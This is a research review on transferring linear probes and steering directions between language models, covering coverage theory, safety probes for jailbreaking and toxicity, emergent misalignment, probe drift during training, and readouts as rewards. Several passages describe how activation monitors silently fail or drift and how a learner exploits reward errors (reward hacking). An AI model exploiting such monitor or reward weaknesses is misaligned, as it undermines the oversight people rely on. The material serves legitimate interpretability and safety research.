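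The 16% recovery on ARC understates how well the carried readout works, because it is measured from a high baseline. The nine targets in that comparison average about 57% correct without a readout and 79% with their own. A recovery of 16% therefore means roughly 60% correct, while guessing would give about 25%. Recovery measured from guessing would be about two thirds. On the same basis, the sentiment probe recovers 80% with ordinary questions, close to the 81–91% that Sadeghi and Becker found for probes carried using text unrelated to the concepts.

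The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question together with a candidate answer, and text of that form evidently produces activations that questions alone do not. Fitting the map therefore requires inputs that resemble those the readout will process, not just inputs on the same topic.

### How much text, and what it saves

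Armstrong and colleagues added suitable prompts to the ordinary questions a few at a time. The table shows recovery by the number of questions added from each dataset. Each added question included all its candidate answers.

| Extra questions | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 16% | 43% | 65% | 77% | 83% | 88% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

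Small samples are unreliable: with ten extra questions, average ARC recovery ranged from 14% to 65%, depending on which questions the researchers drew. The ordinary questions were almost unnecessary, since maps fitted only on prompts of the readout's own kind recovered 87% on ARC and 99% on TruthfulQA.

The map needs no labels from the target, but it may not save many. A correctness direction built directly in the target from 25 labelled ARC questions recovers 86%, about the same as one carried with 200 unlabelled questions. The saving is clearer for sentiment when there is very little data. With ten unlabelled reviews in the map's data, the carried probe was 3.6 points less accurate than the target's full probe, while a new probe trained on ten labelled reviews was 12.7 points less accurate. Carrying a readout is most useful when labels are expensive or there are many readouts to move.

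### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect of the text with a short calculation. Let the rows of $X$ be the source's representations of the fitting texts and the rows of $Y$ the target's, after subtracting the average from each column. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives the map

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Suppose that a linear map $A$ really does connect the two models, so that $Y = XA$ apart from random noise. Then, on average over the noise,

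$$W = SA, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X$$

Let $\delta$ be the source's readout, written as a row of weights. The target's own version is $\delta A$, but the map produces $\delta S A$. The only difference is $S$, which shrinks each direction according to how much the fitting texts vary along it. If their squared values along some direction add up to $s$, then $S$ multiplies that part of the readout by $s/(s+\lambda)$. Where the texts vary a lot, this factor is close to 1, and where they don't vary at all, it is 0. The coverage score is the share of the readout's length that remains:

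$$c = \frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

An engineer can compute it without any labels from the target.

For example, take the dog probe (1, 2) on the first two units of the toy network. Unit 1 separates animals from vehicles, and unit 2 separates dogs from cats. Suppose the target is identical to the source, so any loss comes from the map. The penalty is 1, and the fitting pictures include plenty of animals and vehicles, with $s = 99$ along unit 1. The result then depends on how much the pictures vary along unit 2.

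| $s$ along unit 2 | Carried weights | Coverage | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no dogs or cats) | (0.99, 0) | 0.44 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 1 | (0.99, 1) | 0.63 | 2.98 | 0.98 |
| 9 | (0.99, 1.8) | 0.92 | 3.78 | 0.18 |
| 99 | (0.99, 1.98) | 0.99 | 3.96 | 0 |

If the pictures used for fitting include no dogs or cats, the carried probe detects animals in general. Its coverage is still 0.44 because it keeps the part that separates animals from vehicles. A probe can therefore have moderate coverage even after losing the distinction the engineer wanted.

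Coverage also limits how far the carried readout can point away from the target's own. For each direction, $S$ keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ and loses a share $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$. The squares of these two shares never add up to more than 1, so the lost part of the readout is at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length. The map $A$ may then enlarge the lost part more than the rest, which gives

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|\delta A\|}$$

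Here $\theta$ is the angle between the carried readout and the target's own, and $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. The bound is loose. In the toy example, where $\kappa$ is 1 and coverage is 0.92, it allows an angle of up to 23°, but the actual angle is about 2°. The guarantee also holds only under the assumption that a linear map connects the models wherever the fitting texts lie.

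Average coverage for the ARC readout was 0.31 when the fitting text was mathematics problems, 0.58 when it was ordinary questions and 0.83 after adding questions with answers. Across thousands of combinations of models, texts and seeds, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Most of this correlation comes from differences between fitting texts. For any one text, coverage was usually a poor predictor of which pairs of models would do well. An engineer can therefore use coverage to rule out an unsuitable text, but not to confirm that two models are well matched.

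For that purpose, Armstrong and colleagues suggest replacing the target's activations with mapped ones and measuring how much its predictions change. When the map came from ordinary questions, pairs with smaller changes tended to have higher recovery, with rank correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA.

### Maps that fail on a new domain

Coverage accounts well for a failure reported in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, an earlier 2026 paper by three of the same researchers. Maps fitted on one domain, such as mathematics, predicted very poorly on others. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test with their 11 models, measuring fit by $R^2$ relative to the new domain's average representation. Halfway through the models' layers, a map fitted on one domain had an $R^2$ of 0.48 on new text from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight.

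One linear map fitted on all nine domains reached an $R^2$ of 0.47, almost as good as nine separate maps. A map fitted on eight domains had an $R^2$ of −0.62 on the ninth. So a single linear map can describe how the models correspond across domains, but only if the fitting text includes all of them.

A negative $R^2$ doesn't have to ruin a readout, though. A map can have one because it predicts the wrong average for the new domain, which would shift all the readout's scores equally and keep their order. A readout also needs only a small part of what a map could preserve. At the depth where Armstrong and colleagues placed their readouts, the map for all nine domains had an $R^2$ of only 0.38, so it missed most of the variation in the target. Yet with suitable text, carried readouts worked almost as well as the targets' own.

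Nonlinear maps wouldn't have helped much. They raised $R^2$ by about 0.05 to 0.07. On ordinary questions, they recovered 27% on ARC, compared with 16% for linear maps, and 74% on TruthfulQA, compared with 77%.

### Five probes from one Qwen model

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reached similar conclusions with probes for unsafe text. Lee and Kondor trained probes for five concepts on Qwen-2.5-7B and carried them to other models without using labels there. "Jailbreaking" means attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and "moderation" means content a platform would want to remove. The table gives each probe's AUROC.

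| Concept | Source | Qwen-3B | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Untrained Qwen-7B | Word counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 | – |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

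Untrained networks can look very similar by CKA, but the probes carried to the untrained network mostly did little better than guessing. A flexible map evidently can't create a working probe by itself when the target network has learned nothing. The probe for harmful content scored 0.632, which suggests that some of its signal comes from surface features of the text.

For a stricter comparison, the last column shows a classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur in the text and trains on all the available labels. It beats every carried probe on jailbreaking and moderation, so those two concepts are weak evidence that anything deeper than word use transfers between the models. Sentiment is much better evidence, because the word classifier scores 0.834 and the carried probes score at least 0.966, about the same as probes trained on 500 labelled examples in the target. For toxicity,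 Lee and Kondor built a test in which toxic and harmless texts use similar vocabulary. The word classifier fell to 0.706 on this test, and the probe carried to Qwen-3B fell to 0.852.

The fitting text mattered as much as it did for Armstrong and colleagues. With film reviews alone, the sentiment probe reached 0.966 on Qwen-3B, but the toxicity probe reached only 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe 0.523. With a collection of user messages that included toxic ones, toxicity rose to 0.902 and jailbreaking to 0.941, while sentiment fell to 0.871. The researchers, the concepts and some of the models differ from those in Armstrong and colleagues' work, so these results independently support the idea of coverage.

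Lee and Kondor also used their carried probes to choose among answers. The target model wrote eight answers to each of 461 prompts, and they kept the one with the lowest risk score. According to an AI judge, this cut the share of harmful requests that received a substantive answer from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. Refusals of harmless requests rose from almost none to 5–6%.

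The five concepts belong to a set of 11 probes, and in most of their tests Lee and Kondor matched the models only along directions that at least one of these probes reads. One can therefore check in advance whether the set covers a new concept, but the check is too cautious. For 5 of 21 concepts, it gave a warning even though the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three targets when transferred through a map between the full representations. Lee and Kondor call these cases silent failures because nothing known in advance indicated that the probes would work.

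### The data cost of a map

Lee and Kondor needed far more text than Armstrong and colleagues. For Qwen-14B, whose layers have 5,120 units, the average AUROC over the five concepts rose from 0.763 with about 5,000 rows of matched activations to 0.873 with 76,000. The 76,000 rows contain only about 21,000 different texts, because some datasets appear several times. On Qwen-3B, removing the repeats raised the average from 0.864 to 0.883, although it left fewer than a third of the rows. The variety of the texts therefore seems to matter more than the number of rows.

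The penalty probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Lee and Kondor fixed theirs so low that the map performed the same as one without a penalty. When there are about as many rows as units, a map without a penalty can fit the noise almost perfectly and then predict new texts badly. Armstrong and colleagues chose each map's penalty by testing how well the map predicted texts left out of the fit. Their sentiment probe reached 88.8% accuracy with a map fitted on only 256 reviews.

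Another way to reduce the data needed is to restrict the map to rotations, which leaves about half as many numbers to fit. Lee and Kondor found that rotation-only maps levelled off at an average AUROC of about 0.75, even with all 76,000 rows. The general linear map reached 0.843 with 20,000 rows.

The stretched toy network, with $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, shows how this can happen. The best-fitting rotation is no rotation, so the dog probe stays at (1, 2). In the source, a distant dog at (1, 1) scores 3 and a bird at (2.5, 0) scores 2.5. In the target, the same probe gives the dog, now at (2, 1), a score of 4 and the bird, now at (5, 0), a score of 5, so the bird ranks above the dog. The weights from a general linear map, (0.5, 2), restore the original order. Dar's near-rotations did work between text-embedding models, but contrastive training constrains the inner products of such models.

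### When random directions work as well

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to write insecure code, after which they also put code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed took the difference between the average final-layer activations before and after fine-tuning, and steered against it. This reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, steering with random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

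Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models. In 6 of the 12 pairs, the mapped direction reduced the number of affected answers by 13 to 46. But random directions, or directions perpendicular to the mapped one, did about as well, so the reduction is not evidence that the map carried over the right direction.

Low coverage could be one reason. Syed used 115 prompts and a fixed penalty, and worked at the final layer, where maps are hardest to fit. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on 600 prompts from nine domains, the maps explained 27% of the variance halfway through the models but only 3% at the end. Syed's direction also separates two versions of a model, not two kinds of text. If the fitting activations came from only one version, they may have varied little along that direction, and ridge regression would have shrunk most of the map's response to it.

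However, poor coverage can't explain why random directions worked. Random directions had barely affected the same models in the earlier tests, so the mapped directions may have been long enough to disrupt the output whichever way they pointed. The models are probably not the problem, since three of the four are among the 11 that Armstrong and colleagues used, and in that study random directions carried through the map did no better than guessing on ARC and sentiment.

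Syed's mapped direction also failed as a readout in one pair. The direction carried from Qwen to Gemma distinguished the two versions of Gemma with 23% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it pointed largely the wrong way.

A readout can fail to transfer even when two networks have similar coordinates. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares two copies of one 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction made that copy misbehave less often, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code copy made the medical copy misbehave more often. Both copies started from the same weights, so their coordinates should still be similar. They apparently learned different things that people call by the same name, and fitting a map between them on more text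 can't correct that.

### Whether larger models are easier to translate between

With a well-fitted map, transfer hardly improves with size, mainly because it is already nearly complete in small models. The TruthfulQA readout recovered 98% on average across all 11 models, and its recovery was unrelated to how much the two models differed in size. Lee and Kondor's probes averaged 0.892 on Qwen-3B and 0.899 on Qwen-14B. They also used 2,000 unlabelled texts to carry a sentiment probe from Pythia-70M to larger models of the same family. It reached an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.875 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.859 and 0.885 for probes trained on those models.

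The ARC readout is an exception, because it carried over better from larger sources. Most of the difference came from the two smallest sources, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their recovery ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%. Size mattered here because a source must have learned a concept before its readout can carry over, and the two smallest models had barely learned this one. Llama-3.2-1B's own correctness direction lowers its ARC accuracy from 37% to 34%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's raises its accuracy only from 45% to 49%.

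This may also help explain a size threshold in Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026). According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that steering directions for most concepts transfer between models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters, and less well below that size. Armstrong and colleagues found no such drop for a refusal direction, which carried over almost fully even to their two smallest models once the map had suitable text. The Pythia probes are also a counterexample, although they read a concept instead of steering with it.

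Agarwal's experiment may also be too small to locate a threshold. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that it covered five models and 20 ordered pairs. The success rate was 71.0% with directions carried from another model, 68.0% with the models' own directions, and 65.7% at baseline. Because the models' own directions gained only 2.3 points over the baseline, we can learn little from success rates about whether carried directions work.

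Larger models often have better readouts of their own. The correctness direction raises ARC accuracy to 65% in Gemma-2-2B, 85% in Gemma-2-9B and 89% in Gemma-2-27B. A carried readout therefore tends to be more accurate in a larger target model, even if recovery stays the same.

The largest models in these tests are Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which Armstrong and colleagues ran at reduced numerical precision. Steering experiments have used larger models. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction that shortens the reasoning of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by suppressing expressions of self-doubt. The researchers mapped it into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters and tuned its strength. It shortened their output by 32%, 30% and 35%, compared with 30% in the original model, while random directions carried through the same maps made the output slightly longer. These results don't show how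 well a probe would transfer to a model with 235 billion parameters.

### Different families and different seeds

Models from one family share much of their design and often their training data, which could make it easier to move readouts between them. When the map's data contained only ordinary questions, the ARC readout recovered 45% within families and 11% across them, though both figures are very uncertain. With suitable text in the data, it recovered 85% within families and 88% across them.

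A common origin also seems to help mainly when the text is unsuitable. Armstrong and colleagues carried readouts from four base models, which have had no instruction tuning, to instruction-tuned models. With ordinary questions as the text, the TruthfulQA readout recovered 85% in the instruction-tuned version of the same model and 72% in other instruction-tuned models. With suitable text, it recovered 99% and 97%, respectively.

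None of these studies moves a probe between two training seeds of one model, the comparison that bears most directly on whether networks become more alike as they get larger. This should be easier than moving a probe between families, because two seeds share their architecture, layer width and training data. Inputs have much the same neighbours in different seeds of Pythia-410M, which supports this expectation. But if one seed barely represents a concept, as can happen with rare concepts, no map between the seeds will recover it.

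The PolyPythias collection already has the networks needed for a direct test. Someone could carry the same probes between its seeds at every size, using the same suitable text for all the maps, and compare them with probes trained on each target. If carried probes already work nearly as well as target-trained ones in small networks, as the results between different models suggest, increasing network size can improve transfer only slightly for common concepts. A trend with size would be more likely to appear for rare concepts, which small networks may not have learned well enough to represent in similar ways.

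## Whether a readout from another network could serve as a reward

A translated probe is useful if it is right about most of the inputs it is given. A reward is also used to train a network, called the learner. The learner produces several outputs, the reward scores them, and training adjusts the learner's weights to make the high-scoring outputs more likely. Errors in the scores therefore affect the learner's later outputs, and the learner's representations change during training.

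An engineer could use another network's readout as a reward in two ways. The simpler way is to run the other network on the learner's outputs and apply the readout to that network's activations. This requires no map between the two networks, but it scores only what the learner writes. To reward something about the learner's own activations, the engineer has to translate the readout and apply it to the learner.

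### Choosing the output with the highest score

Suppose that the translated score and the native score, the one that the learner's own readout would give, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at $r$. An output with a translated score of $t$ then has an average native score of $rt$. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve averages 2.51, so choosing the best of 100 outputs by the translated score gives an average native score of

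$$r \times 2.51$$

With $r = 0.9$ this is 2.26, which is 10% less than choosing by the native score would give. The reduction is 10% for any number of outputs.

A correlation of 0.9 may be optimistic. If the native probe is the best linear one and both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, a translated probe's correlation with the native score within each class equals the share of the separation it keeps. The probes Sadeghi and Becker moved between models kept 65–79% of the separation. Under those assumptions, their correlation would be 0.65–0.79, which would give between 1.6 and 2.0 standard deviations and still make a useful reward.

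Rare, large errors do much more damage. Suppose the translated score equals the native score for 99% of outputs and is 4.87 too high for a random 1%. The overall correlation is still 0.9. The table gives the average native score of the output with the highest translated score.

| Outputs to choose from | Bell-curve errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

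Among 100 outputs, there is a 63% chance that at least one has an inflated score, and such an output is almost always chosen, whatever its native score. Choosing from 100 outputs is therefore worse on average than choosing from 10. With 1,000 outputs, about ten have inflated scores and the best of those is chosen, so the average recovers slightly. An ordinary test of the probe would hardly reveal the problem, because the errors lower the AUROC by at most about 0.01 if they are equally common in both classes.

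*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) fitted a reward model to an agent's early experience, froze it, and continued training the agent against it. In one seed, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed, but the average effect across seeds was small and not statistically significant. That reward didn't come from another network's activations, so the test is only an analogy, but it suggests that a good average result wouldn't make a translated reward safe to use.

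A reward can also fail because it barely varies. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a network to write practice tasks, using a probe on a frozen reference model to score how useful each task would be. Some probes classified held-out tasks well but gave almost the same score to every task the network was currently writing, so they provided almost no training signal. Accuracy and calibration on a fixed test set were not enough to predict whether a probe would make a useful reward.

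### How long a readout lasts while its network changes

A readout translated for a learner may stop fitting it as training continues. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in twelve ways, and applied the old probes without change. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices caused a drop of that size in 43% of cases, or 54% when combined with quantization. Across all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, and probes for refusal were the least fragile, with large drops in 8%.

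New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models generally still represented the concepts. Duan also fitted a map between the old and new activations without using labels. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed repair in a targeted set of tests.

Unchanged probes did much better in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had two successors, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

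A probe's output doesn't change when activations move at right angles to its weights, which may explain part of this. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88–98% of the available separation, compared with the 82–86% they would have kept if rotation were the only cause of loss and the two classes formed round clouds.

The choice of concept may also explain some of the difference between the two studies. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Duan also used it for the refusal probe, the most stable of the four probes.

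Scores can shift between models even when their order stays the same. On a separate set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the reasoning models at the same threshold. A shift that affects all answers to a prompt equally wouldn't matter if the reward only compared those answers with each other, but it could distort a reward given only for scores above a fixed threshold.

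The evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains networks using rewards, is mixed. Tsatsos found that some models trained only this way had barely changed from their base models. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found that an unchanged probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning. A probe refitted to the changed network reached 0.792, recovering only about half the loss. Refitting can correct for a shift in how the network represents information, but it can't restore information that has become harder to read linearly.

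The decline can be very fast. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Unchanged probes were also at chance in all six pairs of networks trained from different seeds, as the reordering argument predicts for a fixed readout. A linear map with an offset, fitted without labels, restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the performance lost to drift. Dingeto worked mostly with a synthetic setting, but reports the same pattern in Duan's larger models.

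The number of training steps alone is a poor guide to how long a readout will keep working. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's performance on benchmarks. One type, fitted to an 8-billion-parameter model after 400,000 steps, still had an AUROC of 0.74 after 2.6 million steps. Another type's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 between checkpoints of a different model. An engineer using a translated reward would therefore have to test it regularly during training and refit the map when it fails.

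### Before the learner has the concept

The translated readout can't serve as a reward at the very start of training, because the learner doesn't yet represent the concept that the readout is supposed to detect.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked this process in the Pythia models. Each of their prompts lists several people or things with a task assigned to each, adds some distracting text, and ends with a question about which task belongs to one of them. For questions with six assignments that Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the table shows how often a probe could still read the correct task from the network's activations. They used a new probe for each checkpoint.

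| Training steps | Wrong answers | Probe picked the correct task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 23% |
| 8,000 | 321 | 23% |
| 32,000 | 306 | 51% |
| 143,000 | 272 | 83% |

Guessing among the six tasks would be right about 17% of the time. A reward based on this information would have been mostly noise for the first 8,000 steps, even with a probe trained directly on the learner. In a similar test, probes did better on larger models. They ended at or barely above the guessing rate on the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached 65–71% on those with at least a billion.

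Changing the network's activations could correct its errors before a probe could reliably identify which change to make. At step 8,000, the researchers repaired 239 of 298 errors by moving the activations in the direction of the correct task, but only 56 when they used the task that the probe picked. By the end of training, they repaired 241 of 271 errors with the correct task and 174 with the probe's choice. The early obstacle in this model was therefore mainly identifying the correct task from the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, both kinds of repair improved substantially during training.

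Inputs known to show the concept could supply the missing pairs for the map. For a dog readout, an engineer could keep a collection of photographs with and without dogs, run both networks on it at intervals, and refit the map each time. The engineer would turn on the reward only after the translated readout separated the two groups on photographs not used for fitting. A small collection may be enough. Armstrong and colleagues carried over a refusal direction almost fully by adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to ordinary questions. But their models had finished training, and nobody seems to have tested this schedule on a network that is still learning the concept.

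The proposal also weakens the case for translation. If the engineer knows which photographs show dogs, they can use those photographs to train a new probe directly on the learner, without a second network. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about refusal, since the prompts that define a refusal direction in one model can also define one in another.

Dingeto's alternative is to train small readouts together with the network, so that training keeps chosen content readable. In Pythia-160M, keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the language-modelling loss by 0.010, a change indistinguishable from zero. Without continued training of this kind, the content became harder to read within a few hundred steps. The method needs correct targets throughout, so it teaches the network the concept rather than relying on networks becoming alike.

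Something similar might solve Turner's puzzle about the genome. A crude inborn detector wired to the retina, where locations are predictable, could signal when a face is probably in view. A readout could use those signals to learn where the rest of the brain represents faces. The genome could then attach a reward to a learned concept without specifying the concept's location in advance.

### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

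A reward is supposed to change what the learner does, so it matters whether the direction that reads a concept best has much influence on behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker tested this using a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average representations of examples with and without the concept, and $\Sigma$ describes how representations vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for this variation. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches $\Delta\mu$.

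Suppose unit 1 averages 2 higher on true statements than on false ones, while unit 2 has the same average on both. Within each group, each unit has a variance of 1, and the two units have a correlation of 0.8 because sentence length affects both.

| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Alignment with unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 1 |

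The best probe subtracts unit 2 to cancel the effect of sentence length. But if the network's behaviour depends only on unit 1, steering along this probe's direction puts part of the change into unit 2, where it has no effect on behaviour.

Trained models showed the same separation. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, $\Delta\mu$ had an AUROC of 0.60–0.89, well below the 0.96–0.98 of the best probes. When directions were compared at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, those that steered best were closer to $\Delta\mu$ in all six cases. The order held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

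How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$. For sentiment, it worked about as well as $\Delta\mu$, and an intermediate direction worked 27–56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers found the directions and steered on the same kind of text.

For a third concept, whether a model can reach the correct answer to a question, probes also kept more of their performance than steering directions did when translated between models. Translated probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance score. Steering makes a model decline to answer more often, and translated directions produced 30–79% of the effect of native ones on questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent.

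These results are only indirect evidence about rewards, because reward training changes a network's weights and steering doesn't. The direction with the highest AUROC might still make a better reward than $\Delta\mu$, because it ranks outputs more accurately. The study does show that successfully translating a probe to a new network is weak evidence about how the same concept affects behaviour there.

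Usama and Chang tested whether information that models share affects their answers. They trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, then used it to predict another model's success from that model's activations. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome.

Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% changed, but there were only five such problems. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed on average. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but mostly don't use it to produce answers.

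The probe's margin was only about three percentage points, so it may have found just a small part of what the models represent about correctness, and removing that part would change little. Usama and Chang also note that their method would miss information stored nonlinearly. Their result may not extend to concepts that models share more strongly. Ognev and colleagues steered four models using 12 entries from their shared dictionary, and the three models of equal width responded almost identically to the same relative strength. The dictionary was trained to match the models, so these entries are a favourable selection.

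A readout may still work as a reward even if what it measures has little influence on the network's current behaviour. A network may represent that a claim is doubtful and still make the claim. If the readout is accurate, rewarding better answers could train the network to use information that previously had little effect on its answers.

### Rewards that researchers have read from activations

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in answers from Gemma-3-12B. The model must then keep, withdraw or correct each claim, and two more probes score its withdrawals and corrections. The researchers trained these probes to reproduce the judgements of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Scoring a response with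 the probes costs about one ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini. A language model also checks that the response is readable and relevant.

The reward probes read a frozen copy of Gemma from before this training, so changes in the learner's activations can't make the readout outdated. However, the learner can still start to produce text unlike anything the probes were trained on.

The complete system, in which the probes chose the best of 32 proposed corrections each time, hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved what followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so the reward accounts for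 only part of the improvement.

Another approach is to keep refitting the readout during training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) does this with a linear readout of the learner's own activations, which estimates how much reward the learner will receive. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter model, the estimates correlated at 0.83 with the target values. But this readout only predicts a reward that comes from elsewhere, and those rewards supply the labels for refitting.

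No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have moved a probe from one network to another, separately trained network and then trained the second network to raise the probe's score. Prasad and colleagues note that the network supplying the reward could differ from the learner, but they used the learner's own starting checkpoint. The case for a reward across networks is therefore inferred from separate results about translation, drift and rewards from frozen copies.

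The case for using another network's readout as a reward is fairly strong if that network only has to judge the learner's text. The judge can stay frozen, its readout needs no translation, and the two networks don't have to be alike. The reward could even start before the learner has acquired the concept that the readout measures, because the judge already has it.

Rewarding the learner's own activations is much more speculative. An engineer might do this to make the learner represent a claim as doubtful, not just add a caveat. The map then has to stay accurate while the reward changes the representations it reads. Duan and Dingeto repaired maps after ordinary further training, which didn't reward the networks for a higher probe score, so their success doesn't show that the same repair would work under such a reward.
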